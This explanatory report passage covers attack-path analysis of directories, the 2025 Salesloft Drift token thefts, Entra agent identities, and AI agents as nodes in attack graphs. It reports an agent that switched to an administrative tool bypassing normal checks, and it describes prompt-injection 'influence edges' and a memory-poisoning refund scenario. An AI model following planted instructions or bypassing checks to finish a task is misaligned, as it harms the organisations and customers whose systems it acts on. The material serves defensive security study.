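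Choke points therefore seem to be strongest in the directories that need them least. If only six users have a path, removing a node that carries 80% of the paths is easy but protects very few people. In the badly run directory, far more users are exposed, and no single repair helps much.

But real mistakes may be less scattered than ADSynth's random ones. Administrators copy bad settings from one machine to another and put large groups inside powerful ones, which creates shared weak points. In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, almost every active machine was a dangerous starting point, yet 78 changes more than halved the number of such machines. ADSynth also gives many users close to 20 sessions each, whereas most people at the university had one or two. Nguyen and colleagues did not test SpecterOps' BloodHound Enterprise directly because they had no access to its code.

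SpecterOps reports that its customers often reduced their Tier 0 exposure by over 30% in the first 30 days, and that one had eliminated every known path to Tier 0 after six months. These are a vendor's figures for customers who had decided to fix the problem, but they suggest that large reductions are possible.

### Snapshots, missing edges and unused paths

A map of logins goes out of date within hours. If BloodHound collects data at noon and Dana logs on to the file server at midnight, the map will not contain Priya's path. Administrators can reduce this problem by collecting data often. Bouillot and Gras recommended using an ordinary account for regular monitoring, because it can read most of the directory without exposing a powerful credential. This monitoring is less complete than an audit with full rights, but it can alert administrators when a dangerous new edge appears. ANSSI now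 advises organisations to repeat the analysis whenever there is a change in which systems they most need to protect.

Repeated collection doesn't reveal kinds of edge that BloodHound doesn't support, such as the links between office and cloud directories before SpecterOps added them. BloodHound has also shown control where none existed. A *trust* between two directories lets users of one prove their identity to the other. Older versions drew this as an edge of control, although proving your identity to a system doesn't let you take it over. SpecterOps has since redesigned these edges so that a trust between two separately administered directories no longer counts as control unless someone has weakened its default protections.

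Past behaviour is a poor guide to whether a path will be used, because an intruder has different aims from the account's owner. The workstations where every user was an administrator had sometimes been set up that way for years without anyone noticing, because the users never exercised their rights. An intruder who took over one of their accounts used the rights immediately. Sceptics can still point out that most possible paths will never be used.

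Another good reason to remove a permission is that nobody uses it. SpecterOps' *BloodHound and the Adversary Resilience Methodology* describes monitoring certain risky permissions for 14 months without recording a single relevant event. When the permissions were removed, "nothing broke". A map of possible paths does not show whether somebody is using one now.

### Detecting movement as it happens

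*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) looked for actual lateral movement in 15 months of login records from the file-storage company Dropbox. The records included about 784 million successful logins by 634 accounts among 2,327 machines. Most were routine events such as print jobs, so the researchers filtered them down to about 3.5 million.

Large companies have too many unusual logins to treat each one as a sign of an attack, because people cover for colleagues, return from holiday or repair machines they rarely touch. An alarm for every new combination of user and machines would have gone off more than 24,000 times.

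Hopper relies on a different observation. Intruders move through a network because their first victim doesn't have the access they want, so at some point they must switch to somebody else's credentials. Hopper therefore looks for a chain of logins with two features:

- at least one login uses credentials that don't belong to the person whose machine started the chain;
- the chain reaches a machine that this person has not used in the past 30 days, which Hopper takes as a sign that they may not have access to it.

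Suppose an intruder on Alice's laptop logs on to a server as Alice, finds Bob's credentials there and uses them to log on to a second server. Each login looks normal by itself, since Alice uses the first server and Bob uses the second. Hopper works backwards from the second login, finds that Alice logged on to the first server within the previous 24 hours, and identifies her laptop as the possible start of a chain that ended with the login as Bob.

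If Bob had also logged on to the first server that day, he might have made the second login himself, and the records alone wouldn't show who did. Hopper then scores the chain based on how rare its logins are and raises an alert only for the most suspicious chains, up to a daily average that the security team chooses.

Dropbox's records contained no known real attacks, so Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated ones. The records also included an exercise in which Dropbox's own security specialists played the intruder.

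| | Hopper | Best earlier method, same detection rate | Best earlier method, similar number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, out of 327 | 309 | 309 | 156 |
| False alarms in 13 months | 3,560 | 27,927 | 3,556 |

Hopper detected 94.5% of the attacks with about nine false alarms a day. Of the 18 it missed, nine involved wrong information about a machine, such as who owned it. The other nine followed routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days. Hopper would have caught these nine if it had been allowed to raise more alerts.

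A company with a security team can manage nine false alarms a day, but over those 13 months the team would have investigated more than 3,500 of them and found one exercise. The detection rate also comes almost entirely from simulations that the researchers designed around the same idea of an intruder who collects new credentials. The exercise is better evidence because the specialists chose their own route, and the researchers did not look at it until they had finished designing Hopper. Hopper ranked that route as the most suspicious chain of the day.

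Hopper does not look for software that spreads by itself or for intruders who move without leaving a login record. It also ignores any chain of logins that uses only the original person's credentials. It can therefore miss an intruder whose first account already has access to the target, or an AI agent whose original grant was too broad, because neither has to switch credentials.

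## The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025: an AI chat agent's access as a stepping stone

In August 2025, intruders used stolen credentials to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. The credentials belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent run by the software firm Salesloft that talks to visitors on companies' websites. The companies had given Drift access to those records.

Humans chose every step of the intrusion, and the route that investigators found did not involve talking to the chat agent. Drift was only a node on that route. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents themselves moved through the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

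### What the customers had granted

The stolen records were in Salesforce, an online service where companies keep sales contacts, deals and support requests. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce so that the chat agent could save visitors' details there. They used OAuth, a common system for letting one service use another on a customer's behalf. Once an administrator logs in and approves the connection, Salesforce issues a token that gives Drift access from then on.

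Drift has to store the token to use it at any hour. Anyone who copies the token can use it too, without a password or a second proof of identity, because the login has already happened. The customer's grant to Drift therefore added an edge to the attack graph, from wherever Salesloft kept the token to the customer's records.

### From a code repository to the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an investigation firm that Google owns, and published Mandiant's findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruders used Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its code, to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that customers had issued to Drift.

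| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, according to Mandiant's timeline |
| 8–18 August | The intruders copy records from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report on the thefts |
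| 28 August | Google warns that any token connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

The first two steps are the least well explained. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, how they reached the cloud environment, or why the tokens were there. Mandiant's final summary adds that the intruders searched for secrets through GitHub and copied some that were stored as software settings. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) infers that AWS keys stored with the code opened the cloud environment. This fits Mandiant's summary, but SpecterOps says it filled gaps with "informed speculation", and Salesloft has not confirmed the inference.

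The August thefts are better documented. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says intruders exported large volumes of data, including customer accounts, support cases, sales opportunities and lists of users. They then searched the copied data for credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Google's analysts judged that their main aim was to collect credentials.

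Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 leaves out any affected company that had not yet checked or chose to stay silent.

### Five days at Cloudflare

One affected customer, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed account. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company and Salesforce to manage customer support.

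The intruders first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days they studied how the support team handled cases. They returned on 16 August to count the cases, and on 17 August copied their text in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

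The stolen text included customers' contact details and their correspondence with the support team, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs act on customers' Cloudflare accounts. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. It also reported that the intruders had not compromised any of its services or infrastructure.

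Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, 11 days after the first login and three days after Salesloft cut the connection. Salesloft had published a notice on 20 August asking customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not indicate that attackers had already stolen tokens.

### A path across company borders

Suppose an online shop once pasted its Cloudflare API token into a support request. The path to the shop's account has five edges:

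| Edge | Why control passes along it | Who could have seen it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's GitHub account → Drift's cloud environment | Probably keys stored with the code | Salesloft |
| Drift's cloud environment → Drift's token for Cloudflare | Drift stored its customers' tokens there | Salesloft |
| Drift's token → Cloudflare's support cases | Cloudflare had approved the connection | Cloudflare, Salesforce and Salesloft |
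| Cloudflare's support cases → the shop's API token | The shop had pasted it into a case | Cloudflare and the shop |
| The shop's API token → the shop's Cloudflare account | The token still worked | Cloudflare and the shop |

Nobody could see the whole path. Salesloft could see that its cloud environment held tokens for many companies, but not necessarily what those companies' customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare could see that Drift had access to Salesforce, but not that someone could reach Drift's tokens from a GitHub account. The shop's account depended on Salesloft's security, even though the shop might never have heard of Salesloft.

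Lambert's advice to protect everything a valuable machine depends on is hard to follow here. To work backwards from its account, the shop would need information from both Cloudflare and Salesloft that neither is likely to publish. A practical substitute is to treat each vendor as a single node, assume an intruder might control it, and work out what the tokens the vendor holds would open. This doesn't require knowing anything about the vendor's internal systems.

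It does require knowing which vendors have tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* quotes a security expert who thinks most organisations don't know every application connected to their online data. Okta sells identity-management tools, so it has an interest in saying this. But if the expert is right, many companies' maps would have lacked even the one edge they could have seen.

The ability to cut edges was just as uneven. Drift's store of tokens was a choke point for hundreds of companies, so cancelling the tokens on 20 August removed every edge from Drift to Salesforce at once, whereas a customer could remove only its own. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, so the main route into its customer data did not exist. Its Secureworks business had shut down its Drift system and all the connections in April 2025, after the intrusion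 began but four months before the thefts.

### What Drift needed and what its tokens allowed

SlashID's *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025) lists Drift's tasks in Salesforce, which were creating and updating records of potential customers and contacts, saving chats and logging meetings. It also lists the permissions Drift requested, which went well beyond those tasks.

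| Records in Salesforce | Needed for the listed tasks? | Access that Drift requested |
|---|---|---|
| Potential customers and contacts | Yes, to create and update them | Read all, create and edit |
| Support cases | No | Read all, create and edit, including the description |
| Sales opportunities | No | Read all, including the value of each deal |
| Marketing campaigns | No | Read all |

Drift may have had uses for some of the extra access. For example, a chat agent could look up a visitor's company to decide which salesperson should reply, or open a support case when a customer asks for help. But opening a case doesn't require permission to read other customers' cases. If Drift had lacked that permission, the intruders could still have taken Cloudflare's sales contacts, but not the support text with the 104 API tokens.

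The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, also concludes that Drift had far more access than a chatbot needs. It advises customers to object when an application requests such broad permissions, and says that companies often approve a connection and then forget about it. However, SlashID says many applications request too much access because the available permissions are not specific enough. A customer may then have to choose between granting too much access and not using the product.

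Even SlashID's list appears incomplete, because it doesn't mention Salesforce user records, which the intruders also queried. Someone who reviewed only the listed permissions would therefore have underestimated what the tokens allowed.

### Support cases as a junction

Customers sometimes include credentials in Cloudflare support cases when they paste in a log or a key while trying to fix a problem, even though Cloudflare does not ask for them. Permission to read support cases could therefore also give someone control of accounts elsewhere, but no list of permissions would show this.

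SpecterOps says Salesforce acted as a "credentials broker" because so many companies kept secrets in its records. This made it one of Crandell's credential watering holes, and a support database is easier to overlook than a password vault. Support staff, salespeople and connected applications may all be able to read the database, and the credentials inside may lead to systems at many other companies, so it has many edges leading in and many leading out.

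A company can cut the outgoing edges by finding and revoking the credentials, without changing who can read cases. But it can revoke only the credentials it controls. Cloudflare could replace its own API tokens, but if a customer had pasted in a password for another service, only the customer or that service could change it. Cloudflare therefore urged customers to replace any credentials they had shared.

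Some companies besides Cloudflare also reported that the stolen support data included passwords, keys and system configurations, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

### How far the stolen credentials led

The evidence that the intruders looked for further credentials is strong. The evidence that they got into other systems with them is weak.

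Cloudflare recorded one attempt to use such a credential. On 9 August, three days before they first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruders tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The test failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the intruders may have found it in another Drift customer's data. If so, they were trying out stolen credentials while the thefts were still going on.

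The email thefts are better documented, but the intruders did not need credentials from support cases to carry them out. They read the mailboxes with tokens that customers had issued to Drift for email. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could open only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

SlashID's claim that the intruders were "turning secrets into infrastructure" goes further than the evidence. It points out that one of their addresses belonged to AWS, but anyone can rent a server from AWS, so the address does not show that they had used a stolen key.

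The most widely repeated example concerns Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce. In November 2025, intruders used Gainsight's tokens to get into its customers' Salesforce systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected systems. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift thefts, so one theft may have led to the other. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) quotes an outside expert who compared the sequence to a Russian nesting doll. SiteGuarding's *Gainsight hacked* reports that a spokesperson for the criminal group ShinyHunters also claimed the group had compromised Gainsight through Drift.

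Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, later published findings that cast doubt on this. Someone claiming to be behind the thefts had sent Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, dating from October 2017 to August 2023. By late November 2025, only about 23% of them still existed in Gainsight's systems. The full set could have existed there only around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts.

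If the intruders had used the Drift data to break into Gainsight in autumn 2025, they would probably have found newer tokens. The two thefts could still be connected, because the stolen records could have included an old file of tokens, and the sender may not have included everything. Gainsight would also benefit from showing that nobody had recently broken into its systems, and its logs go back only a year. But Mandiant never found where the tokens came from, so it is still a conjecture that the Drift thefts led to the Gainsight thefts.

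Parameswaran writes that a token from 2017 was still usable in 2025, because such tokens could stay valid until someone cancelled them. An administrator who approves a connection may therefore create an edge in the attack graph that lasts for years after everyone has forgotten about it. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours.

### Why the thefts looked like normal traffic

A request with Drift's token looked to Salesforce like a request from Drift. Microsoft (2026) reports that the intruders' activity often looked just like that of a legitimate connection and did not trigger the usual alerts about suspicious logins.

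Hopper looks for a switch to someone else's credentials, so it would have had little to detect here, because the intruders had made that switch before they reached the customers. Each customer's records showed only that Drift's identity had read data it had permission to read.

The requests did come from the wrong internet addresses, however. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known list of addresses, and to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. The intruders who stole Cloudflare's data used rented servers that were not on the list. If Salesforce had accepted the token only from Drift's addresses, those logins would have failed. Such a rule creates a joint condition, like the backup and its key, because an intruder needs both the token and access from an approved address. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for all connections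 between companies.

Soon after the Drift thefts, Uren (2025) predicted in *Exploiting Authorization Sprawl Is the New Black* that breaches of one provider that affect many customers would become normal. In June 2026 an intruder got into Klue, a market-intelligence service, and used its stored credentials to copy customers' Salesforce data. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed they were affected.

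## AI agents as identities on the map

Drift reached its customers' records with tokens that Salesloft stored, so every customer depended on Salesloft to protect those tokens. A company can instead give an AI agent an identity in its own directory, where administrators can see the agent's permissions and disable it. Microsoft offers this through Entra Agent ID, part of its cloud directory, Entra ID. In July 2026 SpecterOps extended BloodHound Enterprise to cover these identities, putting agents on the same map as a company's people, machines and service accounts.

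### Agent identities and their blueprints

An *agent identity* is an account for an AI agent. Microsoft defines it as a special kind of service principal, the type of account that programs use in Entra ID. Administrators can give it permissions as they would any other account. Its entry can name a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. An agent that needs a mailbox or has to join chat channels can also have a user account.

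An agent identity has its own permissions but, unlike most accounts, no credentials. Those belong to its *blueprint* (Compass Security, 2026), a template from which a company creates agents of the same kind. In Microsoft's example, a company uses one sales assistant blueprint to create separate agent identities for its North American, South American and other sales teams. When the North American assistant needs to open a file, the service that runs it presents the blueprint's credential to Entra ID and eventually gets back a token for the North American identity.

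According to Microsoft, an agent that acts on behalf of a signed-in user can open only what that user is allowed to open. An agent that acts on its own authority uses its own permissions, no matter who asked for the work.

The design closes some routes. An intruder can't take over a single agent by adding a password to its account, because the account can't hold one. Microsoft also bars agents from some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that an agent can still hold other strong roles, such as Exchange Administrator.

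Microsoft lists clearer records as another benefit, since sign-in logs identify agents explicitly. But the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft's cloud, show an agent's requests as those of an ordinary application or user. Microsoft says investigators have to match these requests against the sign-in logs.

### One credential for many agents

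Whoever controls a blueprint's credentials can act as any agent created from it. According to Datadog Security Labs, a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each organisation, whereas an ordinary application has one. A software supplier can publish a blueprint for its customers. If 40 customers each created 250 agents from it, one credential would give access to 10,000 identities. The customers would have to rely on the supplier to protect that credential, as with Drift's tokens.

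Dividing dangerous permissions between agents doesn't help if the agents share a blueprint. If one agent can copy the directory's encrypted backup and another can read the key that decrypts it, an intruder who takes over the blueprint can do both.

An administrator can also set some permissions on a blueprint so that all its agents inherit them, including agents created later. Datadog Security Labs notes that these inherited permissions don't appear on each agent's own entry, so a reviewer who checks only that entry could miss them.

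Defenders can also use the blueprint as a choke point. Microsoft describes disabling it as a rapid "kill-switch" for every agent created from it, and advises against using the same credential for unrelated blueprints. It recommends separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams, so that an intruder who takes over one group can't reach the others through a shared blueprint. A coordinating agent can also use a temporary identity that disappears when the task ends.

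### Agents that share or borrow an identity

Some agents share an identity. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, all the older unpublished agents in a project use the same one. If one agent needs to read test documents and another needs to change a customer database, the shared identity must have both permissions, and either agent can use both. Microsoft warns in its documentation of the shared identity's "broader blast radius".

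New Foundry agents get their own identity and blueprint by default, according to Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience*. Older agents still share identities, and developers can't yet upgrade them in place. They have to create a new agent from the same definition, so the shared identities will probably last as long as companies keep their old agents.

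*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents that act under a person's identity. An employee who builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming, can connect it to other systems with their own account. Everyone who uses the agent then gets results fetched with the employee's access rights.

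Suppose Rosa, who works in finance, builds an agent to answer questions about travel budgets and uses her account to connect it to the company's files. Leo, a trainee, is allowed to use the agent but can't open finance files. The path runs from Leo to the agent to Rosa's account, and then to everything she can open, including salaries. Each grant is reasonable by itself, since Leo needs travel information and Rosa needs the salary files.

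Two variations make the path longer or easier to enter:

- If Rosa makes the agent public without requiring a login, the path starts from anyone who has the link.
- If the agent starts an automated workflow, the workflow runs on connections that its author embedded in it. It can start a further workflow with different connections, and Leo's own rights may play no part in any of the decisions.

How much Leo gains depends on the agent's tools. He might get the salaries if the agent can search every file that Rosa can open, but not if its only tool fetches one travel spreadsheet. An edge meaning "this agent acts as Rosa" doesn't record which tools the agent has, so it shows only the most that Leo could access. A colleague with permission to edit the agent could gain more access than Leo, because they can change its instructions and tools while it continues to use Rosa's credentials.

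SpecterOps chose to draw an edge only when its software can confirm the relationship. Shamir argues that edges need "defensible semantics" and that the aim isn't the largest possible graph. As a result, the July version left out some known relationships, including who shares a connection and who may only run a workflow. It also left out Foundry's agents and their identities, so the map did not yet include the shared project identity, which was a real edge.

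### Steering an agent through what it reads

In all these cases, someone gets to use an identity's rights through a login, a credential or a setting. An AI agent can also be influenced by the text it reads. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so it may treat an instruction inside an email or document as if it came from its user. Practitioners call this *prompt injection*. It is a form of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate rights uses them for someone who doesn't have them.

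The map can include an *influence edge* from whatever an agent reads to the agent. This edge points the opposite way from the permission behind it. Permission to read a ticket queue gives the agent access to the queue, but it may also let whoever writes to the queue influence the agent. A permission review would normally treat read access as safer than write access.

Suppose a company has two agents. A mail agent reads the customer support mailbox and turns messages into tickets. A deployment agent reads the same ticket queue and installs software updates on the company's main server.

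| Edge | Type | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider → mail agent | Influence | The mail agent reads messages from anyone |
| Mail agent → ticket queue | Control | The mail agent can create tickets |
| Ticket queue → deployment agent | Influence | The deployment agent reads tickets to decide what to install |
| Deployment agent → server | Control | The deployment agent can install software there |
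| Server → customer database | Control | The server stores the database password |

Computing reach with and without the influence edges gives very different answers:

| Starting point | Reach by control edges only | Reach with influence edges |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing further | Mail agent, queue, deployment agent, server, database |
| Mail agent | Queue | Queue, deployment agent, server, database |
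| Deployment agent | Server, database | Server, database |

The mail agent can only read one mailbox and create tickets. Neither permission covers the server or the database, so an administrator who mapped only permissions would conclude that an outsider has no path to them.

An influence edge is weaker than a control edge, because the agent may ignore the planted instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, and 50–80% of the time against coding agents already in use. The survey covers work through April 2026, so newer models may resist these attacks better.

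Even a low success rate can matter if the attacker can keep trying. If each of the two influence steps worked 10% of the time, a single email would have a 1% chance of steering the deployment agent. A hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts may not be independent, though, because a model that reliably recognises one kind of trick will reject it every time.

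An agent also reads its own memory, so one session can influence another. In a scenario Chu constructs, a customer attaches a document with a hidden instruction to a support ticket, and the helpdesk agent saves the instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, while handling a different ticket, the agent retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session's logs look routine. In a longer version, the helpdesk agent passes a summary contaminated by the instruction to a billing agent, which treats it as information from a trusted agent.

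Chu attributes every attack on agents' tools in the survey to agents taking in what their tools return without marking how far to trust it. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping two graphs in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. A mailbox belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to open it and may find hostile instructions inside.

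The company can break the path from the outsider and keep both agents. It could require an engineer to approve each installation, and it could also restrict the deployment agent to updates that have already passed review. With that restriction, an outsider might affect when a reviewed update goes live but couldn't choose what the server runs.

### Least autonomy

Parisel turns influence edges into a procedure for auditing a company's agents. Least privilege limits what each agent can do directly, while *least autonomy* also limits what it could bring about through other agents. The theory's two main concerns are *gatekeeping*, where an agent without access to sensitive data can approve someone else's access, and *composition*, where an agent's real scope depends partly on the actions of agents it can influence.

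The model draws an edge from agent U to agent V if both of these conditions hold:

- U can write to something that V can read, or the two can message each other directly;
- their influence score is at least θ, a threshold that the company chooses.

The score relies on a distance between resources:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Parisel's example uses a multiplier of 1.75 for its most important comparisons:

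| Where the two resources are | Smallest shared unit | *D* | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finance team | The team | 3 | 0.014 |
| Two finance teams | Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| Finance and Engineering | Operations | 1 | 0.219 |
| Finance and Legal | The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |

If the agents share a resource, the influence score is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. If they can message each other, the score is the greatest distance between any action of U's and any action of V's, when that is larger. An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of all actions available to it or to any agent it can reach by following edges.

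A company satisfies least autonomy if it has explicitly approved every edge, no agent's effective autonomy covers too great a distance, and there are no forbidden combinations of agents. In one forbidden combination, an agent that requests access can influence the agent that decides on the request. In Parisel's example, one agent writes the evidence that another reads before approving a release. Each agent has a narrow role, and you would find the problem only by analyzing both.

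Much of this restates older models, as Parisel partly acknowledges when discussing Harrison and colleagues and attack graphs. Effective autonomy is the same idea as reach. Authority to approve access resembles the grant right in the take-grant model, and in 1979 Bishop and Snyder traced how information passes from a writer to a reader. Their examples dealt with the danger that someone would learn a secret, while least autonomy deals with how the same flow can change what the reader does. That matters much more when the reader is a language model with permissions of its own. Requiring approval for each influence edge is also a useful addition, since few companies are likely to have a list of these edges.

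The threshold is a weaker part of the theory. In the ticket queue example, the mail agent can write only to the queue and the deployment agent can read only the queue. The distance from the queue to itself is zero, so the score is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the edge. The deployment agent is dangerous because of what it can write, but the score for a shared resource counts only what it can read. Parisel intends the score to be zero here and leaves the protection of the shared resource to local controls, but an audit that relied on the graph would miss the path to the server.

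The threshold can also exclude chains of influence. Suppose a finance agent writes to a finance queue, a second agent reads that queue and writes to an engineering queue, and a third agent reads the engineering queue. Each linked pair shares a queue in only one division and scores at most 0.055, below the example's threshold of 0.219. Neither edge appears, although the finance agent may be able to influence engineering in two steps. Parisel warns that limiting direct influence does not rule out longer chains, but the search for chains uses only the edges that passed the threshold.

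Setting the threshold to zero restores these edges but creates the opposite problem, because every channel then counts. The model also treats direct messages as running both ways, since an agent that receives a task can send back a result containing hostile instructions. This is a sensible precaution, but it quickly connects everything. If a coordinating agent gives tasks to 20 workers and influence runs only from the coordinator to the workers, there are 20 ordered pairs in which one agent can reach another. If influence runs both ways, there are 420, which is every possible pair, so the graph would show the same reachability for a company with good controls as for one with none.

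The risk from a channel between agents depends more on what it can carry than on whether it exists. A worker that returns free text can send the coordinator a new instruction, while one that can return only a rating from 1 to 5 may mislead the coordinator but can't instruct it. Parisel notes that the model does not yet distinguish filtered channels from unfiltered ones. Parisel tests the model only on an invented company with ten agents, and nobody has shown how many false alarms it would raise in a real company.

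### Permitted steps with an unintended result

Chu defines *semantic privilege escalation* as a series of tool calls *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ in which the agent is authorized to make each call, but their combined effect exceeds what someone intended to authorize. The term predates Chu's definition. JumpCloud's *What is Semantic Privilege Escalation?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pieces together sensitive information from basic staff records and aggregate finance data.

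Checking each call separately can't detect this. Rule-based attack graphs already handle harmful combinations, such as the backup and its key, but only if someone has written the rule. Chu's definition adds a comparison with what someone intended. This makes it hard to apply, because a permission table doesn't record intentions and a short request rarely states them completely. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many actions one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

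Researchers also disagree about what counts as escalation. *Conflux* (2026) distinguishes it from an adversary's use of existing authority. Suppose an employee who may read both staff and finance records asks an agent to combine them for a bad purpose. This could be semantic privilege escalation under Chu's definition if the company never intended the combination, but it would probably not count under the *Conflux* definition, because the employee already had access to both. The narrower definition is easier to enforce but further from what the company cares about.

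An agent can exceed its intended scope without any attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent tasked with enrolling a student. After a standard tool failed because of a temporary fault, the agent switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the normal checks, although it had not tried all the standard tools. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, so this case is weak evidence of how often the strongest models do the same. But it shows that an agent may take a path on the map simply because that path is a convenient way to finish its task.

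### Inherited access or new routes

Security writers disagree about whether agents create a new problem. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Privilege Escalation and Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) describes escalation through agents as "inheritance plus borrowing", because the agent has its creator's access and anyone who can give it instructions borrows that access. Rosa's travel agent fits this description. An ordinary program running under her account could have created the same path years ago.

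Datadog Security Labs similarly thinks that blueprints pose the same kind of danger as third-party applications, but that each credential gives access to more identities.

Chu counters that some threats to agents have no direct equivalent in traditional software, since harm can come from a combination of authorized actions or appear weeks after the attack. Systems for managing agents can also introduce new attack routes. The security company Silverfort found that a role for managing agents in Entra ID also let its holder take over service accounts unrelated to agents. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that this could have led to control of an organisation's entire directory. Silverfort told Microsoft about the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April.

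That flaw is evidence of a new route, but it was a mistake in a new product, and such mistakes also occur in products unrelated to AI. Influence edges are stronger evidence. In the ticket queue example, the deployment agent has ordinary rights that a human engineer might also have had. The outsider's path exists because the company gave those rights to something that reads tickets and may follow instructions in them.

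A fraudulent email could also persuade an engineer to install something harmful, but the engineer may find the request strange and ask a colleague about it, while an agent may process thousands of messages without anyone looking. Both sides of the dispute can be right about different parts of the graph, since agents usually inherit the rights at the end of a path and often add edges that lead to those rights. A company that reviewed only the inherited permissions would be assuming that its agents add no such edges.

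### Delegation that shrinks

One way to limit the damage is to make authority shrink at each handover. A user's permissions are *P*₀, the user gives an agent a smaller set *P*₁, and the agent gives a helper a smaller set still:

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

For example, a programmer who can change 200 code repositories might ask an agent to fix a failing test in one of them. The agent would get permission to change only that repository. If it asked a helper to read the error log, the helper would get permission only to read that log. An intruder who took over the helper couldn't use the programmer's other permissions.

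Two existing types of token, Macaroons and Biscuit, let any holder add restrictions but prevent holders from removing them. An agent can therefore narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, and the recipient can't widen them again.

Common tools for building agents mostly don't do this by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared four of these tools against eight requirements, including authority that only shrinks, short-lived credentials and access decisions made outside the model. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

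| Tool | Requirements met by default | Does authority shrink at each handover? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | None | No |
| CrewAI | None | No |
| AutoGen | None | No |
| MCP | One fully, five partly | No |

MCP restricts each token to one server, so an intruder can't use a stolen token on a different server. But it doesn't narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the other three is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own limits. The comparison therefore shows what a developer gets without extra work, not how companies have set up their agents. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, although they cite independent research that reached a similar conclusion about a partly overlapping set of tools.

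They then built a program that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each handover. In 2,000 simulated cases, an intruder who took over a helper could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when every agent carried the same broad token. This difference is largely due to the test's design, because the broad token covered all 8,100 actions and the narrow ones covered only the helper's task. The result confirms that the program worked as designed but doesn't estimate the benefit in a real company, where tokens vary and few would open everything. The timing result is more informative. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a good reason to leave such checks out.

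Shrinking delegation wouldn't stop the outsider in the ticket example. The mail agent already has only the two permissions it needs. Even if the deployment agent's token worked on only one server for ten minutes, the outsider's path would remain, because the deployment agent's authority doesn't come from the mail agent. Shrinking limits the authority passed down a chain of delegation, but influence can cross between chains through anything that agents share.

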